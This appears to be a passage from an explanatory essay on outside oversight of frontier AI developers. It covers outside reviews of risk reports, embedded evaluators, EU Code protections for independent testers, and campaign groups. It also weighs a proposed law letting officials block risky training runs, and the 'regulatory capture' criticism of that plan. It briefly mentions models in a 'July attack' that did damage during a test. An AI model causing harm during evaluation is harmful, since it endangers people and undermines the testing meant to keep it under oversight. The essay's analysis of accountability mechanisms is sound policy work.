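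An outside review of an Anthropic risk report goes further, because the reviewers examine the evidence and the reasoning. Version 3.0 of the policy introduced these reviews in February 2026 but required them only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet need one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review too, so the company's executives are no longer the only people who can start one.

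Embedded evaluators work inside a company for a time and can see much more. In the invented example, one could ask why 22 of the 42 successful attacks had become harmless overnight. But the company can end the arrangement or discourage staff from talking to them, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften criticism. The contract should therefore give evaluators a fixed term and the right to publish disagreements.

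The EU Code similarly protects independent researchers who test models already on the market, when any waiver has already taken effect. If they follow the agreed rules, the company may not retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

Campaign groups usually work without special access, by comparing public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the decision rules of eight AI companies with the Code's requirements, which makes gaps in the companies' promises easy to find. The Midas Project compares such promises with what companies publish at launch, which is how it raised the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think. These groups can act within days and don't need permission, but they can't find a waiver that left no public trace or make a company respond.

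### Should a government be able to stop a release?

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with much stronger checks. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

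The power to block would apply to training, before release. That makes sense for models like those in the July attack, which did their damage during a test.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new rival can't, and it knows its own methods well enough to influence the tests. It might also welcome a rule that slowed competitors down.

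The charge is a good reason to examine who writes the tests, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. The waiting period would apply to whichever company had the much stronger model, which could be Anthropic. Legislators could also exempt small developers. California's law already uses a revenue limit to exempt them from most of its duties. But a small developer can also be careless, and computing costs may fall far enough for one to build a dangerous model.

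Officials may also fail to understand a new model well enough to judge it within 90 days, and the AI Office's 36 evaluators could not examine many models at once. A block could delay a model that closes a security hole. People who want a general pause can instead object that the plan lets the race continue with short interruptions.

The existing checks are weak mainly because they come late. The AI Office may receive a company's reasons on the day of release, and Bonta sued about four months after the attack. Neither a fine nor a court order can recall a published model's weights. A government-ordered stop could come earlier and would also bind the company's rivals.

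A law that lets officials block a training run would not end waivers, because companies would then ask the government for them. Officials can also be slow to explain an exception, as the nuclear regulator was with the Davis-Besse plant. The law should therefore name who may lift a block and require that person to publish the reasons before training resumes.
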